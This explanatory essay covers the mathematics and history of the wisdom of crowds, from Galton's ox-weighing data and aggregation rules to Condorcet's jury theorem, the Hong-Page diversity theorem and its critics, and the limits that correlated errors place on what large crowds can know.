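# The wisdom of crowds in collective decisions, and where counting every voter equally fails

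## What a crowd is asked and how its answers are combined

The "wisdom of crowds" is the idea that combining many people's answers with a simple rule, such as an average or a majority vote, often gives a better answer than asking one person. Psychologists and statisticians study the effect, forecasters use it, and political writers sometimes cite it as a reason to let large groups decide. The standard example is a competition to guess the weight of an ox.

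Visitors to the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth could pay sixpence for a numbered card and guess what a fat ox would weigh after it was slaughtered and dressed. The closest guesses won prizes. The statistician Francis Galton later borrowed the cards and described them in *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907), published in *Nature*. He reported that the organisers issued about 800 cards. The entrants included butchers and farmers, but also people who probably relied on whatever information they had picked up and "their own fancies". Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible cards and ranked the other 787 guesses from lowest to highest. The middle guess was 1,207 lb. Galton gave the ox's actual dressed weight as 1,198 lb, so the middle guess was 9 lb too high, an error of 0.8 per cent. Individual guesses were often much further off, with a quarter below 1,162 lb and another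 quarter above 1,236 lb.

A reader named Hooker wrote that he would have liked to see the ordinary average as well, and estimated from the printed table that it was about 1,196 lb. Galton replied that the average from the full data was 1,197 lb, one pound from the printed weight, and declined to discuss which kind of average was better.

A century later the econometrician Kenneth Wallis went through Galton's papers at University College London and found small mistakes in the printed result. *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (Wallis, 2014) reports that the organiser's letter gave the dressed weight as 10 hundredweight, 2 quarters and 21 pounds, or 1,197 lb, and that the middle guess of the 787 was 1,208 lb. The middle guess was 11 lb out, and the average was right to the pound. Galton's draft had the middle guess and the error right but the ox's weight wrong, so the sum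 did not work, and in fixing it he changed the last digit of the wrong number. Many writers still use the printed figures, including Dietrich and List (2026) in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*.

An exactly correct average is partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb, so the average of 787 independent guesses would typically be off by a pound or two even if the crowd had no common tendency to guess high or low.

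Galton thought the average competitor was probably as fit to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. F. H. Perry-Coste, a Cornish correspondent, disagreed. He suspected that most people who entered these competitions dealt in cattle for a living, and he knew of a butcher's son under thirteen who was already one of the best judges of weight in the district. He argued that Galton had recorded a *vox expertorum*, the voice of the experts. Galton replied that there were too many entrants for most to be experts, and that the highest and lowest guesses were too far off. He admitted that he had no facts to test this and suggested that future cards include a line for "Occupation". It is therefore unknown how many entrants in the best-known case of a wise crowd knew cattle.

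### Four rules, one set of numbers

An *aggregation rule* is a procedure that turns many individual answers into one collective answer. Galton's middle guess and Hooker's average are two such rules, and their results can differ much more than they did in Plymouth. Suppose the five members of a village committee each estimate the cost of repairing the hall roof. Their answers, in thousands of pounds, are 9, 9, 12, 14 and 36.

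| Rule | What it does | Result | What each member contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Adds the answers and divides by five | 16 | A fifth of whatever number they wrote |
| Median | Takes the middle answer in order of size | 12 | One place in the line |
| Plurality | Takes the most common answer | 9 | One vote for one exact number |
| Majority | Takes an answer that more than half support | None here; "more than 10?" passes by 3 to 2 | One vote for one side |

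All four are *equal-weight* rules. None of the results would change if the members swapped slips before handing them in. Dietrich and List call this property anonymity.

Even when every answer has equal weight, an extreme answer can move the mean a long way. If the member who wrote 36 had written 86, the mean would have risen from 16 to 26, while the median would have stayed at 12. A member who thinks the others' answers are too low can therefore raise the mean by exaggerating. This does not work with the median, and Dietrich and List count that in the median's favour. Karl Pearson's *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* records that Galton wanted juries and councils to use the median when they settle sums of money. But extreme answers sometimes carry information. Wallis points out that in the ox data, trimming the highest and lowest guesses moves the mean towards the median and so away from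 the true weight.

Taking the median is similar to holding a majority vote. A majority of the committee would say that the roof will cost more than 11, and a majority would say that it won't cost more than 13. With an odd number of people, the median is the only figure that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. Galton chose it for this reason, arguing that under "one vote one value" most voters would reject any other figure.

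The rules also apply to different kinds of answers. A mean requires quantities on a proper numerical scale, so it cannot combine exam grades of A, B and C. A median requires only an order from low to high. Plurality requires neither, so it works for a list of candidates.

### Judgments and preferences

The same five numbers could instead be the members' views on how much the village *should* spend on the roof. The member who wrote 36 may then care about the hall more than the others do. We could check estimates of the repair cost against the builder's bill, but we couldn't use a bill to show that someone was wrong to want a better roof.

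A *judgment* is an answer to a question whose correct answer does not depend on the vote. A *preference* is a statement of what a person wants, which no outside fact makes correct or incorrect. A preference can rest on a false belief, as when somebody wants slate because they think it is cheaper than tile, but the mistake is in the belief.

The arithmetic is the same for judgments and preferences, but the result means something different. A group combining judgments is trying to find something out, and its answer can be scored. Dietrich and List's theorems on when groups track the truth assume "an independent fact of the matter", as does the older result they generalise, Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem about majority votes. Preferences involve no such fact, so the mean of five wishes is a compromise. Anyone who defends it has to do so on grounds such as fairness or how well people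 fare under it, since the evidence about oxen concerns only judgments.

Real ballots usually mix questions of judgment with questions of preference. When a town votes on whether to raise a local tax to pay for more buses, each voter gives a single answer that combines a judgment about how much the tax will bring in, which the accounts will show within a couple of years, with a preference about whether more buses are worth the money.

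Three people vote on a tax to pay for buses. Ann expects the tax to raise enough and thinks the buses are worth it, so she votes yes. Ben also expects it to raise enough, but he would rather keep his money, so he votes no. Carla would gladly pay for the buses but believes the tax will fall short, so she also votes no. The tax fails two to one, even though two of the three expect it to raise enough and two would want the buses if it did. If Carla is wrong about the revenue, her factual error decided the vote, and correcting it would reverse the result. Ben made no error, but his vote counts the same as Carla's.

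The puzzle arises even where every question is factual. In an example from Dietrich and List, three experts each hold consistent views about the year 2050. A majority judges that greenhouse gases will pass a certain level, and a majority judges that passing it would leave the Arctic Ocean free of ice, yet a majority also judges that the ocean will not be free of ice. The group's answer therefore depends on which questions it votes on.

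Some researchers now propose using votes to set the goal of an AI policy-maker, a system that chooses rules such as tax rates.

### Better than whom?

People often say that the crowd "beats the experts" on questions that have a right answer. That can mean at least four things, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

If the roof bill in the earlier example comes to 11, the five members missed by 2, 2, 1, 3 and 25, and the mean of their guesses, 16, missed by 5. The mean is usually worse than the guess of a *random member*, because four of the five were closer. But it is better than the *average member*, because the members' average miss was 6.6. That average is so high almost entirely because one person guessed 36.

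Many definitions use a version of the random-member test. Steyvers and Miller, in *Cognition and Collective Intelligence*, describe the effect as an aggregate that is often better than most of the individual answers. Reia and Fontanari, in *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), say the term usually means that a crowd does better than most of its members, "including experts". *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) points out that the median is guaranteed to beat half the crowd, regardless of anyone's skill. If the ox is heavier than the middle guess, for example, the middle guess is closer than every guess below it. The Plymouth median beat roughly nine entrants in ten, since only about a tenth of the guesses in Galton's table lie nearer to the true weight.

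Experimenters have often compared a group's judgment with that of its average member. In 1924 Gordon made this comparison by having 200 people rank ten items by weight. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) reports that individual rankings had an average correlation of 0.41 with the true order, while the averaged ranking reached 0.94. Duke Fuqua's *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?* describes a guessing exercise by the decision researcher Jack Soll in which a randomly selected person missed by $45 on average and the mean of all the guesses missed by $1. In both cases, some individual may still have done better than the group.

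The *best member, known only afterwards*, is much harder to beat, because among hundreds of guesses one or two will be very close by chance alone. At Plymouth one entrant guessed exactly 1,197 lb, so the mean tied with the winner and the median lost. The economist Bryan Caplan observes in *Surowiecki's Levy and Peart's Mistake* that the median of an odd number of guesses is itself somebody's guess, so it can never beat everybody, though a mean can. Losing to the winner matters little, because nobody could have known in advance whom to consult, and a person who does best on one question may do badly on the next. Simoiu and colleagues found in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale* that the crowd did at least modestly better than average on every question, while even the best individuals sometimes did poorly. This consistency put the crowd at around the 85th percentile of respondents across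 whole subject areas.

For anyone deciding whom to ask, the relevant comparison is between the crowd and *an expert who could have been named beforehand*. Which does better depends on how well people can spot expertise. Steyvers and Miller note that self-proclaimed experts in weather forecasting are highly accurate, but in other fields neither a person's own claim to expertise nor the opinion of their peers is always a reliable guide. Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2014) account for this mathematically by letting the individual compared with the crowd be chosen according to skill. A simple average then doesn't always win, but they show that some rule fixed in advance, possibly with unequal weights, always does. The ox data can't be used to test this, because the cards didn't record occupations and so nobody can compare the whole crowd with the butchers in it.

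The popular statement of the claim is James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004), which opens with Galton's competition. Surowiecki argues that a crowd is wise under four conditions:

- **Diversity:** each person has some private information, even if it is only an odd reading of the known facts.
- **Independence:** the people around them do not determine their opinions.
- **Decentralisation:** people can specialise and draw on local knowledge.
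- **Aggregation:** some mechanism turns the private judgments into a collective decision.

These conditions are sensible but looser than the ones the mathematics requires. In statistics, independence means that, once the truth is fixed, knowing one person's error doesn't help you predict another's. Five committee members who never discussed the roof but all looked up the same out-of-date price list would be independent by Surowiecki's wording but not by the statistical definition. The conditions also set no minimum for how often members are right, so a crowd could meet all four even if its members were more likely to be wrong than right on the question.

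## Why averages and majorities can beat individuals: the mathematics

The squared error of the mean of several guesses is never larger than the average squared error of the guesses. This follows from algebra, so it holds for any numbers, whether or not the guessers are skilled, diverse or independent. The corresponding result for majority votes needs much stronger assumptions, and under some conditions it implies that a majority is less likely to be right than a single voter.

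### The mean and the average member

Suppose three neighbours guess that the hall roof will cost 4, 10 and 13 thousand pounds, and the bill comes to 11. Their mean is 9. Each neighbour's error has two parts, the distance from the guess to the mean and the distance from the mean to the true figure:

guess − truth = (guess − mean) + (mean − truth)

Squaring both sides gives:

(guess − truth)² = (guess − mean)² + (mean − truth)² + 2 × (guess − mean) × (mean − truth)

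Now average this over the three neighbours. The term (guess − mean)² averages to the variance of the answers. The term (mean − truth)² is the crowd's own squared error, which is the same whichever neighbour we look at. The product at the end averages to zero, because the amounts by which some guesses exceed the mean exactly cancel the amounts by which others fall short of it. After rearranging, we have:

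crowd's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of the answers

| Guess | Squared distance from the bill (11) | Squared distance from the mean (9) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49 | 25 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 13 | 4 | 16 |
| Average | 18 | 14 |

The crowd's squared error should therefore be 18 − 14 = 4, which matches the mean's miss of 2 on the bill. Variance is never negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than its members' average squared error, and it is smaller unless everyone gave the same answer.

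The neighbour who guessed 10 missed by only 1 and so beat the crowd. The identity allows this because it compares the crowd's error with the average individual error, which is high here because the guess of 4 contributes 49 of the 54 points that go into it. The crowd can't be guaranteed to match its best member, who may guess the exact value, as one entrant did at Plymouth.

The guarantee also holds when the crowd is badly wrong. If the bill had been 30, the members' average squared error would have been 455 and the crowd's 441. The difference would still have been 14, even though the crowd's estimate missed by £21,000. *Rescuing Collective Wisdom when the Average Group Opinion Is Wrong*, a 2017 review of ways to combine opinions, gives the example of using a hundred computer-generated random numbers to estimate the year Winston Churchill died. Their mean will do better, on average, than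 one of the numbers picked at random, although the numbers have no collective intelligence.

Many writers call the identity the Diversity Prediction Theorem. More varied answers do not always make a group more accurate, because changing an answer affects both the variance and the members' average squared error. If the third neighbour had guessed 28 instead of 13, the variance would have risen from 14 to 104, the average squared error from 18 to 113, and the crowd's squared error from 4 to 9. Variety helps only when it adds more to the variance than to the average squared error, which happens when the new errors offset the old ones.

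### When being close doesn't count

This all depends on how we score errors. The mean does at least as well as the average member whenever the loss function, the rule that turns an error into a penalty, is convex, which roughly means that each extra pound of error adds at least as much to the penalty as the one before. Squared error and absolute error are both convex, though under absolute error the mean may only tie with the average member.

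Many real penalties are different. A history examiner gives no marks for dating American independence to either 1770 or 1764, although the second answer is twice as far off. In the review's example, four people guess the height of someone who is 180 cm tall. They say 178, 180, 182 and 192, so their mean is 183. If the penalty is the size of the error in centimetres, the mean gets 3 and the members average 4. If the penalty is instead 0 for answers within 1 cm and 1 for all others, the mean gets 1 and the members average only 0.75, because one of the four was right. The mean also does worse if the penalty is the square root of the error, which rises more and more slowly as the error grows. It then gets about 1.7, while the members average about 1.6.

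This may explain why people often choose one estimate instead of averaging several, which looks like a mistake. The review reanalyses an experiment in which 150 students dated 24 historical events and then saw other students' answers. In about 70 per cent of cases, the students kept their own date or adopted another student's instead of blending them. Their final answers were very accurate more often than averages would have been, although averaging would have given a smaller mean error. Whether they were wrong to ignore the average depends on whether they valued answers that were close but not very accurate.

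### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published an argument for majority voting between two options. It uses probabilities because such a vote has no distances to average. He assumed that one option is correct, that every voter has the same competence (the same probability of choosing correctly), and that their votes are independent. If competence is above one half, the majority in an odd-numbered group of three or more voters is more likely to be right than a single voter. Its chance of being right rises with each pair of voters added and approaches certainty as the group grows.

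Suppose two voters join a third, and each is independently right with probability 0.6. The newcomers change the result only if they both disagree with the first voter. They correct a mistake with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144 and overturn a right answer with probability 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The difference raises the group's chance of being right from 0.6 to 0.648. The same comparison applies when two voters join any larger odd-numbered group whose majority leads by one vote. If the lead is larger, two extra votes can't change the winner.

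| Competence of each voter | 11 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |
| 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.16 | below 0.001 |

The bottom row follows from the same theorem. When competence is below one half, added voters are more likely to overturn a right answer than to correct a wrong one, so larger groups do worse and a single voter does best. Anyone who cites Condorcet in favour of large electorates therefore needs separate evidence that voters are right more often than not on the question at hand. They also need evidence about independence, since correlated errors can keep even a huge, competent crowd well short of certainty.

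A competence of 0.55 can describe a crowd in which everyone has a faint idea of the answer, or one in which one person in ten knows it and the rest toss coins. With 101 voters of the second kind, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time, because the coin-tossers' votes roughly cancel out. The 2017 review suggests a way to improve on this, but does not test it on people: add some irrelevant options to the ballot and ignore every vote for them. This removes most of the guessers' votes but none from people who know the answer. With eight irrelevant options, the same 101 voters would be right about 97 per cent of the time, provided that those who don't know the answer choose at random.

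Competence also depends on the question. A juror might usually be right about whether a defendant is guilty but usually wrong about whether he is guilty of exactly ten charges. Competence must also exceed one half whichever option is true. Its average over the two options can exceed one half even when competence for one of them does not.

The review illustrates this with animals watching for a predator. Each animal notices an attack with probability 0.4 and never raises a false alarm. If attacks occur half the time, one animal alone is right 70 per cent of the time, because it is always right when there is no predator and right in 40 per cent of attacks. Five animals deciding by majority are right only 66 per cent of the time. In a large herd, the majority almost always misses an attack, so it is right only about half the time. But if all five animals run as soon as any one of them does,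 they are right 96 per cent of the time. The animals' errors are independent once we fix whether there is a predator. The majority fails because the animals that notice an attack are usually outvoted by those that don't, even though they have better information.

### Giving some voters more weight

Condorcet's voters are equally competent, so there is no reason to treat them differently. When competence varies, the economists Nitzan and Paroush showed that the most accurate rule for independent voters is a weighted majority in which each person's weight is the log-odds of being right:

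weight = log(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the person's competence. The reason is that a vote is evidence. If both options were equally likely beforehand, a vote from someone with competence 0.9 makes the option she chose nine times as likely as the other. A vote from someone with competence 0.6 makes it one and a half times as likely. Independent pieces of evidence multiply, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which is what a weighted vote does. A coin-tosser gets a weight of zero. A person who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, since her vote is a reason to choose the opposite.

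On this scale an expert with competence 0.9 has a weight of about 2.20 and an amateur with competence 0.6 has about 0.41. The expert should outvote five amateurs who all disagree with her, although her answer would then have only a 54 per cent chance of being right, and six amateurs should outvote her.

If the expert sits on a panel with four amateurs, the optimal weights let her decide every time, and the panel is right 90 per cent of the time. With one vote each, the panel is right only 79 per cent of the time, because the amateurs too often outvote her when she is right. With ten amateurs instead of four, the panel is right 81 per cent of the time under equal votes and nearly 91 per cent under the optimal weights, slightly better than the expert alone. Under those weights, the amateurs overrule her only when at least eight of the ten disagree with her.

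The formula requires the true competences, which in practice we have to estimate from past answers. Suppose eleven people all have competence 0.6, and we estimate each person's competence from their answers to five earlier questions. There is a 59 per cent chance that at least one of them will get all five right by luck. If exactly one person does so and the others have mixed records, putting the observed scores into the formula gives that person an infinite weight. The group then follows that person, and its accuracy falls to 0.60, from 0.75 with equal weights. Equal weights would have been optimal here because the differences in the scores were all noise.

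More careful estimates reduce the damage but don't remove it. A longer record helps, as does pulling each person's score towards the group's average before calculating a weight. The review summarises research suggesting that following the better performers works well when track records are good and people differ widely in competence, and that plain averaging does as well or better when people are fairly similar in competence. Equal weighting is therefore reasonable when nobody can tell who is better, though it is rarely ideal.

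### When is a crowd wise?

The same trade-off arises with numerical estimates. Davis-Stober and colleagues call a crowd wise if a weighted average of its members' answers has an expected squared error no larger than that of one member drawn by lot. The weights must be non-negative and fixed in advance, and the lottery may favour the more skilled members. For a single fixed quantity, their condition is:

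(crowd's bias)² + variance of the crowd's answer ≤ the lottery's average of [(member's bias)² + variance of the member's answer]

Bias here is how far an answer tends to be off in one direction, and variance is how much it would vary if the person answered again. For forecasts of something uncertain, both sides also include a credit for answers that move with the outcome.

If an expert's answers typically miss by 1 and those of four amateurs typically miss by 6, with no bias and independent errors, the simple average of the five has an expected squared error of (1 + 4 × 36) ÷ 25 = 5.8. The expected squared error is 1 for the expert alone and 36 for a single amateur. The simple average is therefore the better choice unless we can pick out the expert more than about 86 per cent of the time.

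Weighting each member's answer by their chance of being drawn in the lottery always satisfies the condition, because the argument that the mean beats the average member also holds for unequal weights. From their broader analysis, Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that combining answers is almost always better than trying to pick the best member, even when the members are biased, unless we can identify that member with certainty. They reanalysed a sports-betting experiment in which the experimenters had manipulated the betting information to increase people's biases. The crowd's predictions were not particularly accurate, but still better than the individuals'.

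Their other main result concerns who should join a crowd. A crowd gains most when its members' errors are negatively correlated, so that one person tends to guess high when another guesses low. Independent errors also help, but less. Suppose one forecaster's errors have a variance of 100. Pairing her with an equally good colleague whose errors have a correlation of 0.8 with hers reduces the variance of their average only to 90. A worse colleague, with a variance of 196 but a correlation of −0.3, would reduce it to 53. A less skilled person can therefore be the better addition, if we know how his errors relate to everyone else's.

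### Does diversity beat ability?

A group can also use its differences without averaging anything, by taking turns to improve one proposal. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled this kind of search. Their "agents" are rules that start from one solution to a problem, such as a design for an engine, and move to another that is at least as good. The theorem assumes that:

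- all agents rank the solutions in the same way, and one solution is best;
- no agent reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one agent would move on from it;
- one agent has a higher average score than any other.

When one agent can't improve the solution any further, the next takes over, and the group stops only when no agent can improve it. Hong and Page proved that, with enough agents, a group drawn at random outperforms an equally large group of the best performers from a much larger random draw. They summarized this as "diversity trumps ability".

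*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) gives a small example with four designs worth 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1.

| Starting design | Agent 1 moves to | Agent 2 moves to | Agent 3 moves to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/2 | stays | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | stays | 3/4 | stays |
| 3/4 | 1 | stays | stays |
| 1 | stays | stays | stays |

Agent 1 is the best on average. Starting from the worst design, it gets to 1/2 and stops, and a hundred copies of it would stop there too. If Agent 2 joins, it moves the design from 1/2 to 3/4, and Agent 1 can then take it to the top. A group without Agent 1 never reaches the top from there, so in this example even a diverse group needs the best agent.

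In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objected that the assumptions nearly contain the conclusion. She explained the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six kinds of agent, with Agent 1 the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce every kind, and by assumption all six kinds together always find the best solution. If the die is thrown 10,000 times and only the best fifty agents are kept, they will almost certainly all be copies of Agent 1, which by assumption sometimes gets stuck. The random group wins because it contains every kind of agent, including the best.

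Thompson argued that nothing in this resembles hiring, because an employer can't choose fifty people from six applicants. If copies of an algorithm were told to paint a house, they would all paint the same wall, but people would not. She also found that the theorem was false as stated, because agents may move back and forth between two solutions of equal value without improving anything. The theorem therefore needs the extra assumption that no two solutions have equal value.

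Hong and Page had already said in their paper that the identical copies were an artefact of the simplified version they proved. They wrote that in the general version, the best agents are similar but need not be the same. In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) replied that Thompson's criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she had misunderstood how social scientists use mathematics, but he accepted that her discussion of randomness was valuable.

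That discussion concerned Hong and Page's computer simulation, which doesn't rely on copies. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each agent was an ordered list of three step lengths between 1 and 20. It checked the point each step ahead in turn and moved whenever it found a higher value. Over 50 trials, ten random agents working together averaged 96.1 and the ten best averaged 93.5. Thompson reproduced the result but attributed it to randomness. Groups she built to have the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than the median random group.

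*Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* defends the original interpretation and argues that the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of diversity. One reason to agree is that Hong and Page's measure treats the lists (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) as completely different, although both agents look at the same three distances. Thompson printed the agents from one of her own runs. The ten best use only 10 of the 20 possible step lengths between them, while her sample group of ten random agents uses 19. Diversity measured by the number of different step lengths does explain the result, because a group stops only where none of its steps leads higher, and the random group therefore has far fewer places to get stuck.

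The simulation is still a weak guide to human expertise. The values are random, so an agent can't use the value at one point to predict those nearby, which leaves little room for expertise. In a run with steps of up to 12, the best agent scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3. *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise* reports that the outcome depends on this randomness. On smoother landscapes, where good solutions lie near other good ones, groups of the best performers do better if nothing else changes. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models don't reliably show when.

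A more modest reading survives these objections. According to the philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson, Hong and Page showed that it is not true by definition that choosing the best individuals produces the best team. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, accepts that the theorem doesn't literally apply in realistic cases, but thinks its "baton-passing" mechanism, in which one person carries on from where another got stuck, matters in real democracies. This mechanism requires people to understand and build on one another's proposals. Farrell (2011), in *Collective Wisdom*, is otherwise sympathetic to the result but notes that Page assumes they can.

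*Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* shows that the theorem can't support a majority vote between two options. With only one wrong option, any agent that sometimes fails must stay at that option. The theorem assumes that every agent sometimes fails, so every agent would stay there. This contradicts its other assumption that at least one agent would move on.

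## Shared errors and the limit on what a large crowd can know

Condorcet's theorem implies that a large, competent electorate is almost certain to decide correctly, but only if its members make their mistakes independently. People who read the same newspapers or consult the same price list tend to make the same mistakes. Adding more of them reduces the part of the error that differs from person to person, but not the part they share.

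### What averaging leaves behind

Suppose n people estimate the cost of the hall roof, and each answer has three parts:

answer = truth + b + personal error

Here b is the shared bias, the amount by which everyone tends to miss in the same direction. The personal errors average zero over many questions and have variance s². Any two people's personal errors have correlation r.

The mean of the answers misses the truth by b plus the average of the personal errors, so its expected squared error is b² plus the variance of that average. To get the variance, we add up the covariances between all the personal errors and divide by n². Each of the n errors contributes s² by itself, and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes rs²:

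variance of the average = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] ÷ n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

This gives:

expected squared error = b² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

As n grows, the term with n in it approaches zero, leaving b² + rs². In the table, the bias b is 2 (thousand pounds), s is 6 and r is 0.25.

| People | b² | rs² | (1 − r)s²/n | Expected squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 27 | 40 | £6,300 |
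| 10 | 4 | 9 | 2.7 | 15.7 | £4,000 |
| 100 | 4 | 9 | 0.27 | 13.3 | £3,600 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 9 | 0.03 | 13.0 | £3,600 |

Bias and correlation have different causes and remedies. The committee's estimates are biased if everyone uses a price list that is always out of date, because they will guess low on every roof. A record of past estimates would let the committee correct this by adding £2,000. The estimates are correlated if everyone asks the same builder, who is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The builder's errors cancel out over many roofs, but on any one roof the whole committee misses in the same direction, and no fixed correction removes the error.

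We can't determine the bias or the correlation from a single set of answers. The expected variance within the crowd is (1 − r)s², which leaves out any error the members share. Answers may therefore lie close together because everyone is accurate or because everyone has made the same mistake. If the Plymouth guesses had been unbiased but had a correlation of just 0.01, their mean would typically have missed by 6 to 7 lb, compared with about 2 lb if they had been independent. We can't tell from Galton's cards whether the guesses were correlated, because they all concern one ox.

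### The effective number of voters

The mean of m independent estimates has a variance of s²/m. If we set this equal to the variance above and solve for m, we get the effective number of voters:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people | Limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

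If the correlation between people's errors is 0.1, a thousand people provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and adding a million more would raise that equivalent number by less than 0.1.

Negatively correlated errors would help a crowd, as Davis-Stober and colleagues found, but the average correlation in a large crowd can't be far below zero. Because a variance can't be negative, the average in a crowd of 101 can't be lower than −0.01. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) gives an extreme case with yes-or-no votes. If one juror is right exactly when another is wrong, a third juror has to agree with one of them each time.

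### Ladha's extension of the jury theorem

The same formula gives the variance of the share of correct votes if s² is replaced with p(1 − p), where p is each voter's competence. The share therefore keeps fluctuating in even the largest electorate if the average correlation stays above zero. Whether these fluctuations matter depends on how often the share falls below one half.

According to Kaniovski, Krishna Ladha's *The Condorcet's Jury Theorem, Free Speech and Correlated Votes* (1992) showed that both of Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between votes stays below a limit, and that this limit is lower for larger juries.

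A short calculation shows why such a limit is enough. In a very large crowd, the share of correct votes has mean p and variance p(1 − p)r. Cantelli's inequality, a standard bound on how often a quantity falls far below its mean, then guarantees that the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter whenever p exceeds one half and

r < ((p − ½) ÷ p)²

The correlation must be below 0.11 for a competence of 0.75 and below 0.03 for a competence of 0.6, so a crowd of weakly competent people can tolerate very little shared error. The bound is conservative, and many crowds that exceed it still do well.

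Ladha also found, according to Braha and de Aguiar's *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), that negative dependence between groups can make a majority more accurate even when some voters are poorly informed. For example, a large town might have two newspapers of opposite slant. On any question, the facts favour one paper's slant, and its readers are right with probability 0.9, while the other paper's readers are right with probability 0.3. If each paper is favoured half the time, every reader is right 60 per cent of the time. If the whole town reads one paper, the majority is right only half the time. But if half the town reads each paper, about 60 per cent of voters are right on every question, so the majority is almost never wrong.

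### When the evidence misleads everyone

Jurors who hear the same false testimony will often make the same mistake, so their votes are not independent given only the truth about the defendant. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proposed holding the whole situation fixed, including the truth, the testimony, the discussion in the jury room and any other common cause of the votes. The remaining errors are then particular to each juror, and independence is plausible again. Dietrich and List build on this approach.

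The repair makes the competence assumption harder to defend, because competence then has to vary with the situation. Jurors might be right more often than not across all trials, but not in those where the testimony is false.

Suppose in 90 per cent of situations each voter is right with probability 0.65. In the other 10 per cent the evidence is misleading, and each voter is right with probability 0.4.

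| Voters | Majority right, ordinary situation | Majority right, misleading situation | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.625 |
| 11 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| 97 | 0.999 | 0.02 | 0.901 |
| 1,001 | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | 0.900 |

An infinite crowd is right in every ordinary situation and wrong in every misleading one, so it is right 90 per cent of the time. A court that decides by majority vote and wants to be 95 per cent sure could not get there by adding jurors, even though the correlation between any two votes is only 0.024.

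The 90 per cent limit comes from the majority rule as well as from the evidence. If these figures hold whichever option is correct, an observer who knew them could do better by looking at the margin in a huge crowd, because a 65 to 35 vote would mean the winning option was right and a 60 to 40 vote would mean it was wrong. In practice nobody knows competence that precisely. If it were 0.35 in misleading situations, both kinds of situation would produce a 65 to 35 vote.

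### What "tends to be competent" requires

The crowd of 97 in the table does very slightly better than the crowd of 1,001. It is already right in nearly all ordinary situations, and it is also right by chance in about 2 per cent of the misleading ones, a probability that shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

Dietrich and Spiekermann's condition for larger groups to be more reliable rules out this kind of decline. People *tend to be competent* if, for every amount ε, a competence of ½ + ε is at least as probable as a competence of ½ − ε. For instance, a competence of 0.6 must be at least as likely as 0.4. The example fails this condition because 0.4 sometimes occurs and 0.6 never does. If we change the 0.4 to 0.35, the condition holds, and the majority's accuracy climbs steadily towards 90 per cent as the group grows, without passing it.

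A large crowd can be wrong more often than right even when its voters' average competence is above one half. Suppose the evidence is slightly misleading in 60 per cent of situations, where each voter's competence is 0.45, and excellent in the rest, where it is 0.95. A single voter is right 65 per cent of the time, but the majority of an infinite crowd is right only 40 per cent of the time, because it is certain to be wrong whenever each voter is even slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

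The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems* plots a distribution that meets the condition, with nine levels of competence from 0 to 1. The most common level, 0.625, has a probability of 0.375, and competence is below one half in about 17 per cent of situations. The plotted values imply that a single voter would be right about 60 per cent of the time and an infinite crowd about 75 per cent, assuming the crowd is right half the time when competence is exactly one half.

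Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude in *Jury Theorems* that the infallibility of huge groups is "an artifact of unjustified premises", but that the greater reliability of larger groups is not. The second conclusion depends on the assumption that people tend to be competent. This assumption is reasonable where evidence usually points towards the truth, but it would fail for a set of questions on which most citizens have the same false belief.

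### From majorities to medians

Dietrich and List (2026) extend these results to estimates with many possible values, using the median. Their Theorem 4 keeps Condorcet's assumptions of independence and equal skill, but competence now means that each person is more likely than not to guess at or above the true value, and also more likely than not to guess at or below it. The median's chance of being exactly right then rises towards certainty as the group grows, as the majority's does in Condorcet's theorem.

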